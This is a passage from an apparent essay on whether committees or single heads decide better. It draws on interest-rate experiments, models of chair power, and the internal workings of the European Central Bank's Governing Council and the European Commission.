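In 1997 Britain moved the power to set interest rates from one person, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, to a committee of the Bank of England. Three of the Bank's economists then ran an experiment to find out why committees do better, reported in *Committees Versus Individuals* (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2005). They recruited 170 students at the London School of Economics and divided them into 34 committees of five. The students set interest rates in a simple model economy to move output and inflation towards their targets. They played four rounds alone, eight as a committee and four more alone, with ten decisions in each round.

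In the committee rounds, all five members voted on their own computers and the program applied the median vote. Everybody then saw the others' votes, without names. The scoring was harsher than Blinder and Morgan's. Players lost four points for each tenth of a percentage point, and a bad player could end up far below zero.

Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41. A good mechanical rule, applied with full knowledge of the model, would have scored 85. Committees scored below zero in only one round, at −1.8, whereas individuals did so more often and by much larger amounts.

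Lombardelli and colleagues divided this improvement into two parts. The first came from limiting the influence of very bad players, who pulled down the individual average but had little effect on a median vote. The economists measured it by comparing the average player with the median player in each committee. The second was the committees' gain over the median player, at least some of which the economists attributed to members pooling their judgment and learning from each other's votes. Both parts were statistically significant.

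Practice alone cannot explain the second part. The students' scores dropped when they returned to playing alone, even though they had more experience by then, and the committees' average was 12.9 points above the median player's in these last rounds. But the division probably attributes too much to learning, because the median vote is not always the median player's vote. If five equally good players make their mistakes at different times, the median vote will beat all five without anyone learning anything, as in the jury theorem. The experiment shows that committees did more than neutralise their worst members, but it does not cleanly separate learning from the averaging of errors.

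Discussion did not improve the committees' scores. Each committee played four rounds with discussion and four without, and averaged 67 points with it and 69 without it, an insignificant difference. The students could learn from each other's votes even without discussion, so the result does not show that sharing information is useless. Earlier trials with Bank of England staff had given a different result, possibly because the quality of discussion varied. Some student committees talked only about which rate to set, while others discussed how the economy worked.

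The committees also did roughly as well as their best members, or better. They scored 68 on average, against 65 for the member of each committee with the best individual record, but they did not outscore the best member when the economists chose that member by the final rounds alone. An organisation that could reliably appoint its best decision-maker would therefore lose little by letting that person decide. Lombardelli and colleagues favoured committees because they doubted that anyone could identify that person in advance.

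### Groups with a leader

All these groups consisted of equals, but nearly every real committee has a chair. Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the central-bank game at Berkeley with 252 students in groups of four or eight. About half of the groups had a leader, the student who had scored highest in individual play. The leader reported the group's decisions to the experimenter, broke ties and earned double points.

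The original results were replicated. Groups averaged 86.6 points and individuals 81.1, an advantage of 6.8 percent, and both waited about 3.3 quarters before changing the interest rate. The leaders made no visible difference.

| Type of group | Average score alone, before group play | Average score as a group | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four members, no leader | 78.4 | 87.1 | 8.7 |
| Four members, with leader | 75.5 | 84.1 | 8.6 |
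| Eight members, no leader | 76.8 | 87.1 | 10.3 |
| Eight members, with leader | 78.2 | 88.4 | 10.2 |

After adjusting for the members' ability, Blinder and Morgan estimated that having a leader lowered the score by 0.16 points, with a standard error of 0.74, so a leader is unlikely to have raised the score by more than about one and a half points. Students who did well at the start also tended to do well alone at the end, which suggests that the leaders had not simply been lucky in the early rounds. But the group's average ability predicted its score better than the leader's ability did.

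Groups of eight did slightly better than groups of four, by 1.3 points after the adjustment for ability, though the evidence for a difference was weak. The larger groups needed no more data to reach a decision, and the only advantage Blinder and Morgan could find in them was that they changed the interest rate a little less often. Extending this result to a college as large as the European Commission would be rash.

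The leaders in this experiment had no control over the agenda, could not reward or punish anyone, and rarely needed their tie-breaking vote. Blinder and Morgan add that they chose leaders for cleverness rather than leadership ability, that a 90-minute session is too short for anyone to earn authority, and that a leader might have more to do in a crisis. They would not send an army platoon out without a commander. Still, the result suggests that a college that mostly has to solve problems, and fears domination by its chair, could give the chair few powers with little loss in the quality of its decisions.

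### From students to governments

The subjects in all of these experiments were students playing for about $15 to $25, or roughly £15, and every member of a group wanted the same thing. A French and a German student would both have wanted inflation at 2 percent. Governments often disagree about the target itself. The jury theorem requires an answer that is correct for all members, and when they disagree about the target there may not be one. A member who votes against the majority may have judged the facts correctly but want a different outcome.

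No student had a reason to mislead the others either. In an international body, a member may hide information to protect a national interest, and a chair may do so to gain power. The students all saw the same figures on the same screen, so nobody could dominate the group by controlling what it knew. When they chose an interest rate, the computer applied it, whereas in an international body departments can delay a decision and member states can refuse to comply. Hamilton, like Rittberger and colleagues, attributes much of the difficulty to this stage.

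These differences do not all favour a single head. A group of people from different countries may have more varied information than five Princeton students looking at one urn, which would make their errors less alike. If a single head serves one state's interests, nobody can outvote them. The experiments cannot show how these effects balance, so we cannot assume that the 3.5 percent advantage carries over to international bodies.

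Evidence from real committees is harder to interpret, because nobody knows what the same people would have decided alone. Lombardelli and colleagues cite a 1999 survey in which 79 of 88 central banks used some form of committee to set monetary policy. This shows a broad preference for committees, but governments may want them for reasons other than accuracy, such as making it harder for one politician to capture the central bank.

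Studies of real committees suggest that harmony is a poor sign of good decisions. Lombardelli and colleagues cite Irving Janis, who studied American foreign policy and found that a close-knit group under a strong leader could make decisions that most of its members disagreed with, especially when time was short. They also cite experiments in which the groups that did best on complex tasks were often those that agreed least at the start.

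The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge the independence of a committee's members. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (Howes, Dordal I Carreras and colleagues, 2025) describes members who often disagree, sometimes sharply, behind a public statement that emphasises consensus. Members' opinions may also carry very unequal weight. Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea (cited by Blinder and Morgan) estimated that the views of Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve in the 1970s, counted for about as much as those of all the other members combined. At the Bank of England, by contrast, Governor Mervyn King let himself be outvoted, partly to show that the committee really decided by majority.

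## How much power does the president of the European Central Bank have over its Governing Council?

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the 21 countries that use the euro, keeps its votes secret. The Bank of England publishes every member's vote, which let Mervyn King show the public that his colleagues had outvoted him. After each ECB meeting, the president tells the press what the Governing Council decided and roughly how widely its members agreed. The written account published four weeks later gives no names. Outsiders therefore have to judge the president's power from the rules, the pattern of interest rates and the few occasions when members have quarrelled in public.

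### The Governing Council's rules

The Council has 27 members. Six of them, including the president and vice-president, form the Executive Board, which runs the ECB from day to day. The other 21 are the governors of the national central banks. Bulgaria's governor joined in January 2026, when the country adopted the euro.

These 27 people have only 21 votes. *A new member at the table* (Baez Seara and Deyanova, 2026) explains that the Board members can vote at every meeting, while the governors share the other 15 votes by monthly rotation. The governors from the five largest economies share four votes, so each has no vote one month in five. The other 16 governors share 11 votes, so five of them have no vote in any given month. Governors without a vote may still attend, read all the documents and speak.

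The Council usually decides by consensus. When it votes, a simple majority is enough and the president breaks a tie. On shareholder matters, such as the ECB's capital and the division of its profits and losses, each governor's vote is weighted by the capital that the national central bank has paid in, and the Board's votes have no weight. The Bulgarian governor's vote on interest rates counts as much as the German governor's in any month when both have a vote, but on profits it carries only about one percent of the total weight.

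The rotation favours the Board, which makes up 22 percent of the Council but has 29 percent of the votes. A president with a united Board needs only five of the 15 voting governors to win a vote. But the Board is not always united, and the president cannot choose its members.

The leaders of the EU's member states appoint the president and the other Board members to single eight-year terms. Each country appoints its own governor for at least five years, and many allow reappointment. The president therefore has no say over whether any member is reappointed.

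A president is also very hard to remove. Under the ECB's Statute, which is part of the EU treaties, only the European Court of Justice can retire a Board member early. It can do so only at the request of the Governing Council or the Board, and only if the member has committed serious misconduct or no longer meets the conditions for the job. A country can dismiss its central bank governor on the same two grounds, but the governor can appeal to the court. In 2019 the court annulled Latvia's suspension of its governor, whom prosecutors had accused of bribery, because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence.

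Colleagues cannot remove a president whose policies they dislike, because setting an unpopular interest rate is not misconduct. Their only protection against domination is therefore the ability to block a decision.

The president's main formal advantage is influence over the agenda. The president chairs the Executive Board, which sets the Council's agenda and puts forward proposals, according to the ECB (2026). But the ECB's rules of procedure let any member propose an extra item, and three members together can require the president to call a meeting or hold a vote. The governors also have their own experts. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, employs more people than the ECB, so its president depends much less on the executive for information than a government delegate on a typical international board does.

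### Four models of a committee

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010), in *Monetary Policy by Committee*, compared four models of how such a group might decide, which differ mainly in the chair's powers. A made-up committee of five shows how much those powers matter. The chair wants an interest rate of 1.0 percent, the other members want 1.75, 2.0, 2.25 and 2.5, and the current rate is 2.75.

| Model | How the committee decides | New rate |
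|---|---|---|
| Dictator | The chair decides alone | 1.0 |
| Agenda-setting chair | The chair makes a proposal, which the others can only accept or reject | 1.25 |
| Simple majority | The median member's preference wins | 2.0 |
| Consensus | A change needs more than a simple majority, here four votes of five | 2.25 |

The majority result is 2.0. Three members want that rate or a lower one, and three want that rate or a higher one, so a majority would prefer 2.0 to any alternative.

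An agenda-setting chair can do much better than that. If the committee rejects the chair's proposal, the rate stays at 2.75, which is 0.75 above the median member's preferred rate of 2.0. If that member minds a rate below 2.0 as much as one equally far above it, they will accept a rate as low as 1.25. The chair proposes 1.25 and wins by three votes to two, although four of the five members would have preferred a higher rate.

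Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020), in *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair*, give the general formula. For a chair who wants a lower rate than the median member, the result of a cut is

*i* = *q* + (1/λ)(*m* − *q*),

unless that is lower than the chair wants, in which case the chair simply gets the preferred rate. Here *q* is the current rate and *m* is the median member's preferred rate. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the median member minds inflation above the target compared with inflation below it. If the member minds both equally, λ is one half, and the formula gives 2.75 + 2 × (2.0 − 2.75) = 1.25.

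In this model, the chair has more power the worse the current rate is for the median member. If the current rate were 2.25, the median member would accept nothing below 1.75. If it were 3.0, the median member would accept 1.0, and the chair could get the rate a dictator would choose. Control of the agenda therefore gives the chair the most power when leaving the rate unchanged would be very harmful, as in a crisis.

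The consensus model gives the chair no special power. *Making Monetary Policy by Committee* (Ruge-Murcia, 2010) describes a two-stage procedure. The members first decide by simple majority whether to raise or lower the rate. They then vote on successive steps in that direction, each of which needs a supermajority, until one fails. The last step to pass becomes the decision. In the example, all five members want a cut, so they vote to lower the rate in the first stage. With steps of a quarter of a point and a threshold of four votes, the second stage goes as follows.

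| Proposed cut | Members in favour, by preferred rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.75 to 2.5 | 1.0, 1.75, 2.0, 2.25, 2.5 | Passes 5–0 |
| 2.5 to 2.25 | 1.0, 1.75, 2.0, 2.25 | Passes 4–1 |
| 2.25 to 2.0 | 1.0, 1.75, 2.0 | Fails 3–2 |

The committee stops at 2.25. In the general rule, members are ordered from lowest to highest preferred rate, *M* is the median member's position, and *K* is the number of votes required beyond a simple majority. If the current rate is above what member *M* + *K* wants, the committee cuts it to that member's preferred rate. If it is below what member *M* − *K* wants, the committee raises it to that member's preferred rate. Otherwise the rate stays the same. Here *M* is 3 and *K* is 1, so the relevant members are the fourth, who wants 2.25, and the second, who wants 1.75.

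Any rate between 1.75 and 2.25 will therefore stay in place, even if a majority would like to change it. The same five people, facing the same economy, would settle on 2.25 if they started from a high rate and on 1.75 if they started from a low one. With a unanimity rule, *K* would be 2 and the committee would cut a high rate only to 2.5. A higher threshold makes the committee respond less to new circumstances.

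### The models and the central banks

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia estimated the four models using interest rate decisions at the Bank of Canada, the Bank of England, the ECB, the Swedish Riksbank and the United States Federal Reserve. The consensus model fitted best at all five. This is surprising because the banks have quite different formal rules. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia suggest that the committees share unwritten rules that lead to similar decisions.

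For the ECB, Ruge-Murcia compares the consensus model's predictions with those of a model in which one banker sets the rate.

| | Consensus committee | Single banker | Actual ECB decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate unchanged | 86.7% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Cuts | 7.6% | 50.4% | 10.6% |
| Increases | 5.6% | 49.6% | 6.1% |
| Typical error (root mean square) | 0.225 | 0.809 | – |

The single-banker model does so badly mainly because its banker changes the rate at every meeting, in response to even the smallest economic news, which no real banker would do. A single banker who disliked frequent changes would also leave the rate alone most of the time, and might look much like a committee in these data. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against an ECB president who sets rates alone and changes them constantly than against one who sets them alone but changes them rarely.

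The advantage of the committee model also varies. At the Bank of Canada, the typical error was 0.506 for the committee model and 0.850 for the single-banker model, a much smaller relative improvement than at the ECB. The committee model also predicted that the bank would leave the rate unchanged 54 percent of the time, but it did so 42 percent of the time.

These studies cover interest rates under the ECB's first two presidents, Wim Duisenberg and Jean-Claude Trichet, and predate the large bond purchases that later caused most of the trouble. *An analysis of central bank decision-making* (Demertzis, Martins and Viegi, 2022) covers more than 20 years of decisions by the ECB, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, including those on bond purchases. All three banks seemed to value unanimity and to build consensus in similar ways. They were more often unanimous when tightening policy than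 when easing it.

### How powerful is the Federal Reserve's chair?

The Federal Reserve is a useful comparison because it eventually publishes transcripts of its meetings. These show that the rate-setting committee always adopts the chair's proposal, although at least one member dissents in about a third of meetings.

A chair who never loses a vote could be a dictator or a weak chair who hates losing. *The Role of the Chairman* describes a chairman who makes only proposals that can gain a clear majority, because a defeat could damage the credibility of both chairman and committee. In *Overconfidence, Monetary Policy Committees and Chairman Dominance*, Claussen, Matsen and colleagues (2011) show that a chair who controls the agenda can almost always be on the winning side if the members are overconfident, even though they often disagree.

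To distinguish these possibilities, Riboni and Ruge-Murcia added counter-proposals to the agenda-setting model. The chair makes the first proposal. If it fails, the median member gets to make the next one with probability γ, and otherwise the chair tries again. Every change needs both a majority and the chair's consent. The formula for a cut by a chair who wants lower rates than the median member becomes

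*i* = *q* + ((1 − γ)/λ)(*m* − *q*),

as long as the result lies between what the chair wants and what the median member wants. In the example, a chair who faces no counter-proposals gets 1.25. If there is a one-in-four chance of a counter-proposal, the chair can get only 1.625. At one in two or more, the chair gets nothing better than the median member's 2.0. The counter-proposal never has to happen, because the chair anticipates it and makes an acceptable proposal at the start.

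Riboni and Ruge-Murcia tested this model on 274 meetings between 1974 and 2008, under five chairs from Arthur Burns to Ben Bernanke. They compared it with a model of a dictator who ignores any gap of less than a quarter of a point, which is a fairer comparison than a single banker who keeps changing the rate. A version with a "moderately inclusive" chair fitted better than the dictator model for all five chairs.

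Such a chair can block changes but has trouble imposing them. In the example, a moderately inclusive chair would have to accept a rate cut from 2.75 to 2.0, the same result as under simple majority rule. But if the rate were 1.5, it would stay there, because the chair would veto an increase and the majority would reject a cut. Ruge-Murcia (2022), in *How do central banks make decisions?*, found the same pattern at the Bank of Canada.

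The transcripts give a different impression. Howes and colleagues used them to record what each member of the Federal Reserve's committee wanted over several decades. They found that the chair's preferred change passed almost one-for-one into the decision, while other members' preferences had only a weak effect. Members who dissented also had less influence on later decisions.

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia have a good answer to the first of these findings. They think that chairs adjust their preferences to what the others will accept before stating them in a meeting, so the stated preference would match the outcome even if the chair had little power. This answer works less well for the finding about dissenters. If members lose influence by opposing the chair, they have a reason to give way before a vote, and the chair may have partly shaped the median view. The model would not capture this, because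 it takes the distances between members' preferences as fixed.

A Federal Reserve chair probably cannot stray far from the median committee member's position, but can shift it somewhat. An ECB president should find it harder to do either, because the ECB's rules give the president no veto and the governors owe their jobs to national authorities. *Does politics drive conflict in central banks' committees?* found that the ideology of a country's government affects how far its central bank disagrees in public with the ECB president. The governors are therefore less independent of their governments than they are supposed to be, though this may help them stand up to the president.

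### Three words in London, 2012

By July 2012 investors feared that the euro would break up, and Spain was paying more than 7 percent to borrow for ten years. On 26 July Mario Draghi, who had become president the previous November, told an investment conference in London that the ECB would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, within its mandate. He had not told the Council in advance. Timothy Geithner, then the US Treasury secretary, later recalled that Draghi had no plan at that point.

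Spanish borrowing costs fell the same day, before the ECB had bought any bonds. A speech by an ordinary governor would hardly have had that effect. Investors believed Draghi because they assumed the president could win the Council's support.

Draghi still needed the Council's approval. When the Council met on 2 August, it announced only that the ECB might buy government bonds and that its committees would work out the details. Investors were disappointed, and Spain's borrowing rate went back above 7 percent. On 6 September the Council adopted the programme, called Outright Monetary Transactions. It set no limit on the amount the ECB could buy, but it confined purchases to bonds maturing in one to three years, issued by countries that had agreed to conditions set by Europe's rescue fund. Draghi reported one dissent, which was widely known to have come from Jens Weidmann, the president of the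 Bundesbank.

Draghi could make the promise alone, but he could not create the programme, set its terms or buy the bonds alone. His speech did not include the condition that a country must first agree to a rescue programme. That condition mattered a great deal to Council members who worried about giving governments easy money.

The speech did change what refusing to buy bonds would mean for the Council. Before 26 July, a refusal would have continued the existing policy, but afterwards it would have meant publicly disowning the president in the middle of a panic. In the numerical example, this is like raising the current rate from 2.75 to 3.0, so that the median member accepts whatever the chair wants.

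The episode shows that a president can commit the Council to a course it is willing to take, and make it act faster. It is weaker evidence that Draghi could have committed it to a course that most members opposed. He may have guessed correctly what most of his colleagues would support. Only one member held out, and the leaders of Germany and France issued a statement the day after his speech promising to do everything to protect the euro. If most members had opposed the programme, they could have voted it down, though doing so would have caused terrible damage.

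Nobody will ever know how the bond purchases would have gone, because the ECB never made any under this programme. The promise was enough.

### The long road to January 2015

Draghi's next big project took much longer. The ECB was then aiming for inflation below, but close to, 2 percent. Inflation fell under 1 percent in October 2013 and stayed there. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England had been buying government bonds on a large scale since 2009 to stimulate their economies. Many Germans saw such purchases as a way of financing governments, which the EU treaties forbid.

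The Council moved in small steps. In April 2014 it said unanimously that it was ready to use unconventional measures if it had to. In June it cut the rate it pays on banks' deposits below zero. In August Draghi departed from his prepared text at a conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to warn that investors' expectations of inflation were falling. Investors took this as a hint that he wanted to buy government bonds. In September the Council agreed to buy some private-sector assets, over the objections of a minority.

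Draghi then told the press that the ECB wanted to steer its balance sheet back towards its size in early 2012, which implied up to €1 trillion of new assets. According to a Reuters report that November, the Council had explicitly agreed not to make any figure public, and several governors were angry about his remarks and about what they saw as his secretive management style. Draghi needed the Council's backing for the aim, and he got it at the next meeting in a statement that every member signed.

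In December 2014 Draghi said publicly that a decision to buy government bonds would not need unanimity. The Council approved the purchases on 22 January 2015, after prices in the euro area had begun to fall. The ECB and the national central banks would buy €60 billion of assets a month until at least September 2016. Draghi told the press that all members accepted the purchases as a legitimate monetary tool, and that the majority for starting immediately was so large that the Council did not need to vote.

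He won that majority by making a concession on who would bear any losses. The central banks would share the risk on only a fifth of the additional purchases, and each national central bank would bear the risk on the rest of what it bought. Germany would therefore not have to pay if, say, Italy failed to repay bonds that the Italian central bank had bought.

This episode fits the consensus model well. The Council acted later than Draghi would probably have acted alone, and on terms that made the purchases easier for doubters to accept. A dictator would not have needed that concession, and a president willing to settle for a bare majority might have been able to act in the autumn.

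The delay did harm if the purchases worked as intended, since inflation was far below the target for more than a year. But the ECB needed the national central banks to do most of the buying. The Bundesbank bought German bonds for a programme that its president had opposed. It was legally required to, but the long discussion and the concession must have made it easier to comply.

### The revolt of September 2019

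In June 2019, with a few months left in his term, Draghi said at the ECB's annual conference in Sintra, Portugal, that the economy would need more stimulus if the outlook did not improve. Investors took this as a commitment. In July the Council asked its committees to examine the options. On 12 September it cut the deposit rate from −0.4 to −0.5 percent and restarted bond purchases at €20 billion a month, to continue for as long as necessary.

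The bond purchases caused the most open dissent in the Council's history. According to press accounts, at least seven of the 25 members at the time opposed them. The opponents included two members of Draghi's Executive Board and the governors from Germany, France, the Netherlands and Austria, whose countries together produced more than half of the euro area's output. The *Financial Times* later reported that a committee of experts from the ECB and the national central banks had also advised against restarting the purchases.

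The Council did not vote. Draghi told the press that the consensus in the end was so broad that there was no need to. The next day Klaas Knot, the Dutch governor, issued a statement calling the package disproportionate, and Weidmann told a German newspaper that it went too far. Later that month Sabine Lautenschläger, one of the dissenting Board members, announced her resignation, more than two years before her term was due to end.

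Draghi would probably have got his way even if the Council had counted votes. Any three members could have demanded a vote, and more than six opposed the proposal. They most likely did not ask for one because they expected to lose. They would have needed 11 of the 21 votes to defeat the proposal, and some of the opposing governors might not have had a vote that month.

At most 72 percent of the members supported the purchases, so the consensus model fits this decision poorly, at least if consensus means something like four votes in five. The result looks more like simple majority rule with a determined president setting the agenda. Draghi had also made it harder for the Council to refuse, as he did in 2012, because markets would have reacted badly if it had disappointed them.

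The September 2019 meeting may not be typical, for two reasons. The ECB was easing policy, and Demertzis and colleagues found that central banks are less often unanimous when they ease than when they tighten. Draghi also had only seven weeks left as president, and Howes and colleagues suggest that the pressures that normally discourage dissent weaken near the end of a chair's term. An angry governor had little to fear from him, and he had less reason to protect relationships he would soon not need.

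The open-ended purchases constrained his successor to some extent, because a new president could hardly begin by asking the Council to cancel a programme that had only just started. But the majority that approved the purchases could have ended them at any later meeting, so they were a much weaker commitment than a treaty or a signed contract.

### The Council under Christine Lagarde

Christine Lagarde, a lawyer who had been France's finance minister and head of the International Monetary Fund, became president in November 2019. She inherited the quarrel, and within two weeks she took the Council to a hotel outside Frankfurt to discuss how its members should work together. When asked whether she was a hawk or a dove (someone who favours higher or lower interest rates), she said she would rather be an owl. By most accounts, she listens to the governors before settling on a proposal, whereas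 Draghi tended to work one out with a small circle of advisers.

A president's words can also do damage, as Lagarde found in her first crisis. On 12 March 2020, as the pandemic spread through Italy, a journalist asked her about the country's rising borrowing costs. She replied that the ECB was "not here to close spreads", meaning the gaps between what different governments pay to borrow. Italian borrowing costs jumped, and she softened the remark in a television interview the same day.

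Her clarification did not calm the markets for long. Six days later the Council held an emergency meeting by telephone and approved €750 billion of bond purchases in a single evening. Its 25 members were in 20 different places, and several had doubts about the programme. This large college acted with the speed that Hamilton thought only a single head could achieve. It helped that the members already knew the subject, that staff had a proposal ready, and that nobody needed to consult a government first.

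Lagarde has also given way to her colleagues in public. In June 2022, when inflation was above 8 percent, the Council said it intended to raise interest rates by a quarter of a point in July, and she defended that plan. In July the Council raised them by half a point instead. It also unanimously approved a new tool for buying the bonds of countries whose borrowing costs rose without good reason. Many observers saw a bargain in which members who wanted higher rates got a bigger increase and members who worried about Italy got the tool. Lagarde reported one dissent when the Council began cutting rates in June 2024, and another after a cut in June 2025.

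The ECB announces its decision first, and the president reveals any disagreement within the Council later, at the press conference. Blot, Hubert and Labondance (2025), in *Dissent in Monetary Policy Decisions*, used this gap to separate the effect of dissent from the effect of the decision itself. News of dissent lowered stock prices, especially when the Council had left policy unchanged. On those days, news of dissent explained about a third of the variation in stock prices.

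Describing the Council's meetings to the public gives the president an unusual kind of power over information. The president can choose between "unanimous", "broad consensus" and "large majority", and the choice moves markets. The president also has a strong reason to seek agreement, since dissent is damaging and governors can reveal it themselves. Rieder and Gnan, in *The (Not So) Quiet Period*, used confidential data from 2008 to 2021 and found that Council members regularly broke the rule against discussing monetary policy just before a meeting. Markets reacted to these breaches too.

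The ECB's written rules on how the Council decides hardly changed between Draghi's last meeting and Lagarde's first. Their differences are therefore mostly of style, and the next president could return to Draghi's methods when Lagarde's term ends in October 2027. Baez Seara and Deyanova point out that the chance to argue a case in the Council may matter as much as the right to vote. That helps governors who have no vote in a given month, but it also helps the president, who speaks at every meeting and then reports publicly on what happened.

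## Has the European Commission remained a body of equals?

The European Commission proposes nearly all EU laws, polices competition between companies and checks that governments follow EU rules. Its 27 members are supposed to do this as equals, and the Commission says on its website that each has the same weight in decisions. But its president has a say in who joins, and can dismiss members or change their jobs without anyone else's approval. The president of the European Central Bank cannot choose, dismiss or reassign the other members of its Governing Council.

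### Fourteen votes

The commissioners decide by majority, and the president has one vote like everyone else. Under the European Commission's rules of procedure, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024), a proposal needs 14 votes, a majority of all members rather than of those present. The quorum is also 14, so if only 14 commissioners attend, they must all agree for a proposal to pass. An absence or an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

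Once the college has decided, every commissioner must support the decision, including those who voted against it. The minutes that record votes are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. Hamilton made the same complaint about councils. The EU's answer is to hold all the commissioners responsible. Accordingly, a vote of censure by the European Parliament removes the whole Commission and cannot single out one commissioner.

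The president's advantages are mostly procedural. The president sets the agenda of every meeting, and a commissioner who wants to add an item must normally ask at least nine working days ahead. The college can discuss an item not on the agenda only if the president proposes it. Any member can demand a vote, but the president then chooses whether the college votes on the original draft or an amended one. These powers are close to those of the agenda-setting chair in Riboni and Ruge-Murcia's models.

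### The PVC cartel

In December 1988 the Commission fined a group of chemical companies for fixing the price of PVC, a plastic. The commissioners approved the decision in English, French and German and left Peter Sutherland, the commissioner for competition, to adopt the Dutch and Italian versions. By the time all the texts were ready, in the second half of January, Sutherland had left office. A lower court also found that people who were not commissioners had changed the text after the meeting.

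The companies sued, and the Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v BASF AG* (1994) became the standard legal account of collegiality. The Court reasoned that because commissioners participate equally in decisions, they must deliberate together and all bear political responsibility for the result. The Commission argued that the college only had to decide what to do and could leave the drafting to others. The Court disagreed, because nobody can fully understand a decision without its reasons. After the college has adopted such a decision, officials may correct only the spelling and grammar.

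The judgment also limits what the college can delegate to one member. A single commissioner may order a company to submit to an investigation, which counts as a measure of management, but may not find that the company broke the law. The Court annulled the PVC decision on the narrower ground that the Commission had not authenticated the text with the signatures its own rules required.

Companies facing a fine can thus make sure that the college really took the decision. But it is much easier for a judge to compare texts and signatures than to find out whether a silent commissioner had read the file or felt free to object. The Court's approach therefore works against a member who acts without the college but does little about a president whom the college always follows.

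The Commission's workload soon made the principle harder to apply. In a later case, Germany argued that the college had never properly considered a "reasoned opinion", the formal warning that the Commission sends before it takes a government to court. The lawyer Ian Forrester recounts that the warning bore a vice-president's signature, although nobody had presented the text to the college. The Commission pleaded that it had 5,000 pending cases and sent governments about 1,000 hostile communications a year. In 1998 the Court ruled, as a compromise, that the college must decide together whether to send such a warning but need not approve the wording.

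### Decisions without a debate

The Commission makes only about one percent of its decisions in meetings of the college and the rest through three other procedures, according to *The Internal Organisation of the European Commission* (Calliess, 2024). Calliess is a law professor who worked in the Commission's think tank from 2015 to 2018.

| Procedure | Who decides | What another commissioner can do |
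|---|---|---|
| Meeting | The college, usually once a week | Speak, and demand a vote |
| Written procedure | The college, by silence: a draft passes when the deadline expires, normally after at least five working days | Suspend it with a reasoned request |
| Empowerment | One commissioner, for routine management | Ask the college to give instructions or take the power back |
| Delegation | A senior official, for routine management | Ask the college to give instructions or take the power back |

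Most of this business is technical, and no group of 27 could debate it all. The written procedure respects equality fairly well, since one objection is normally enough to stop a draft. In the surveillance of national budgets and economic policies, however, the president can reject a request for suspension as unfounded, and the Commission's secretary-general then asks the other members for their positions. The president can also authorise a deadline of less than three working days for urgent drafts, which leaves a commissioner with a small staff little time to find a problem.

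Decisions can also be settled before the commissioners meet. Each commissioner has a private office, called a cabinet, and the heads of the 27 cabinets meet every week to prepare the agenda. If they agree on an item, the college can adopt it without debate, and in principle nobody may reopen it. The secretary-general, who heads the permanent staff and reports to the president, chairs this weekly meeting. Members of the president's cabinet chair the special meetings on particular files. Calliess describes how the secretary-general's office, once a neutral arbiter, came to act for the president.

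The Commission very rarely votes. Calliess cites a member of Jean-Claude Juncker's Commission, in office from 2014 to 2019, who said that it had not held a single vote. This is weak evidence of harmony. Members may have settled their differences beforehand, or those who disagree with the president may expect to lose and prefer not to be seen trying. Economists could test these two explanations for the ECB against a long series of interest rates, but the Commission's decisions don't form a comparable series.

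### The resignation of 1999

For most of the Commission's history, its president had little legal power over the other members. Jacques Delors, president from 1985 to 1995, got his way through influence. His successor, Jacques Santer, had much less influence and found that the law gave him little power.

In January 1999 Santer's Commission survived a censure vote over its handling of fraud and mismanagement. It agreed to let a committee of independent experts investigate, and the committee reported on 15 March. Its most damaging finding about an individual was that Édith Cresson, the research commissioner and a former French prime minister, had given her dentist a well-paid advisory job. The committee also wrote that it was hard to find anyone in the Commission with even the slightest sense of responsibility.

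Cresson would not resign, and Santer could not force her to. Parliament could remove her only by dismissing the whole Commission, and it now had the votes to do so. All 20 commissioners resigned that night, most of them over faults that were not their own. Collective responsibility had given each commissioner a strong interest in how the others behaved but no means of acting on it.

The next president, Romano Prodi, made each commissioner promise to resign if he asked. The Treaty of Nice, which came into force in 2003, required a commissioner to resign if the president requested it and the college approved. The Treaty of Lisbon removed the need for the college's approval in 2009, and the European Commission (2010) copied the new rule into its own procedures within three months.

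The version agreed at Nice would have been enough in 1999, since the other nineteen commissioners would hardly have refused to dismiss one colleague when their own jobs were at risk. The change at Lisbon therefore did little more to prevent another such crisis, but it shifted power within the college to the president, who can now dismiss a commissioner even if most of the college objects. The only exception is the High Representative, who runs foreign policy and can be dismissed only with the agreement of the national leaders.

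No president has ever formally used the power to demand a commissioner's resignation. The president could have used it when John Dalli resigned in 2012, after an investigation into tobacco lobbying, and when Phil Hogan resigned in 2020, after attending a golf society dinner during the pandemic. A commissioner who knows that the president can insist has good reason to resign first, so the lack of formal dismissals shows little about how strong the power is.

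A president who fired a commissioner for disagreeing, however, would offend that commissioner's government and might get another critic. The replacement must come from the same country, and its government normally picks the candidate, though the president must agree to the choice. Dismissing enough members to break up a hostile majority would mean quarrelling with many governments at once.

Article 17(6) of the EU Treaty, which contains the dismissal power, also lets the president set the Commission's political guidelines, appoint vice-presidents and decide how the Commission organises its work. Under a separate article, the president assigns portfolios and can reshuffle them at any time. In *Presidential Authority and Presidentialism in the European Commission*, Kassim finds that the presidency has grown stronger in two stages since Santer's fall, first through these formal powers and then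 through how presidents organised the institution.

### Barroso and Juncker

José Manuel Barroso became president in 2004, the year ten countries joined the EU and the college grew to 25 members. The Commission had worked as a college since there were six member states, and open discussion gets harder with every new member. Barroso moved much of the discussion into private talks with individual commissioners. Commissioners may speak frankly in these talks, but only the president hears what all of them think.

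The Treaty of Lisbon was supposed to shrink the college to two thirds of the number of member states, which would now mean 18 commissioners. National leaders kept one commissioner per country because they feared that Irish voters would reject the treaty a second time. The treaty still gave the Commission a stronger president.

Juncker went further in 2014. As the lead candidate of the party that won the most votes in the European elections, he claimed a personal mandate for a "political Commission". He divided the college into two tiers. Seven vice-presidents each led a team of commissioners working on a theme such as energy, while the other 20 commissioners ran the departments. A commissioner could not put a proposal on the college's agenda without the support of the responsible vice-president.

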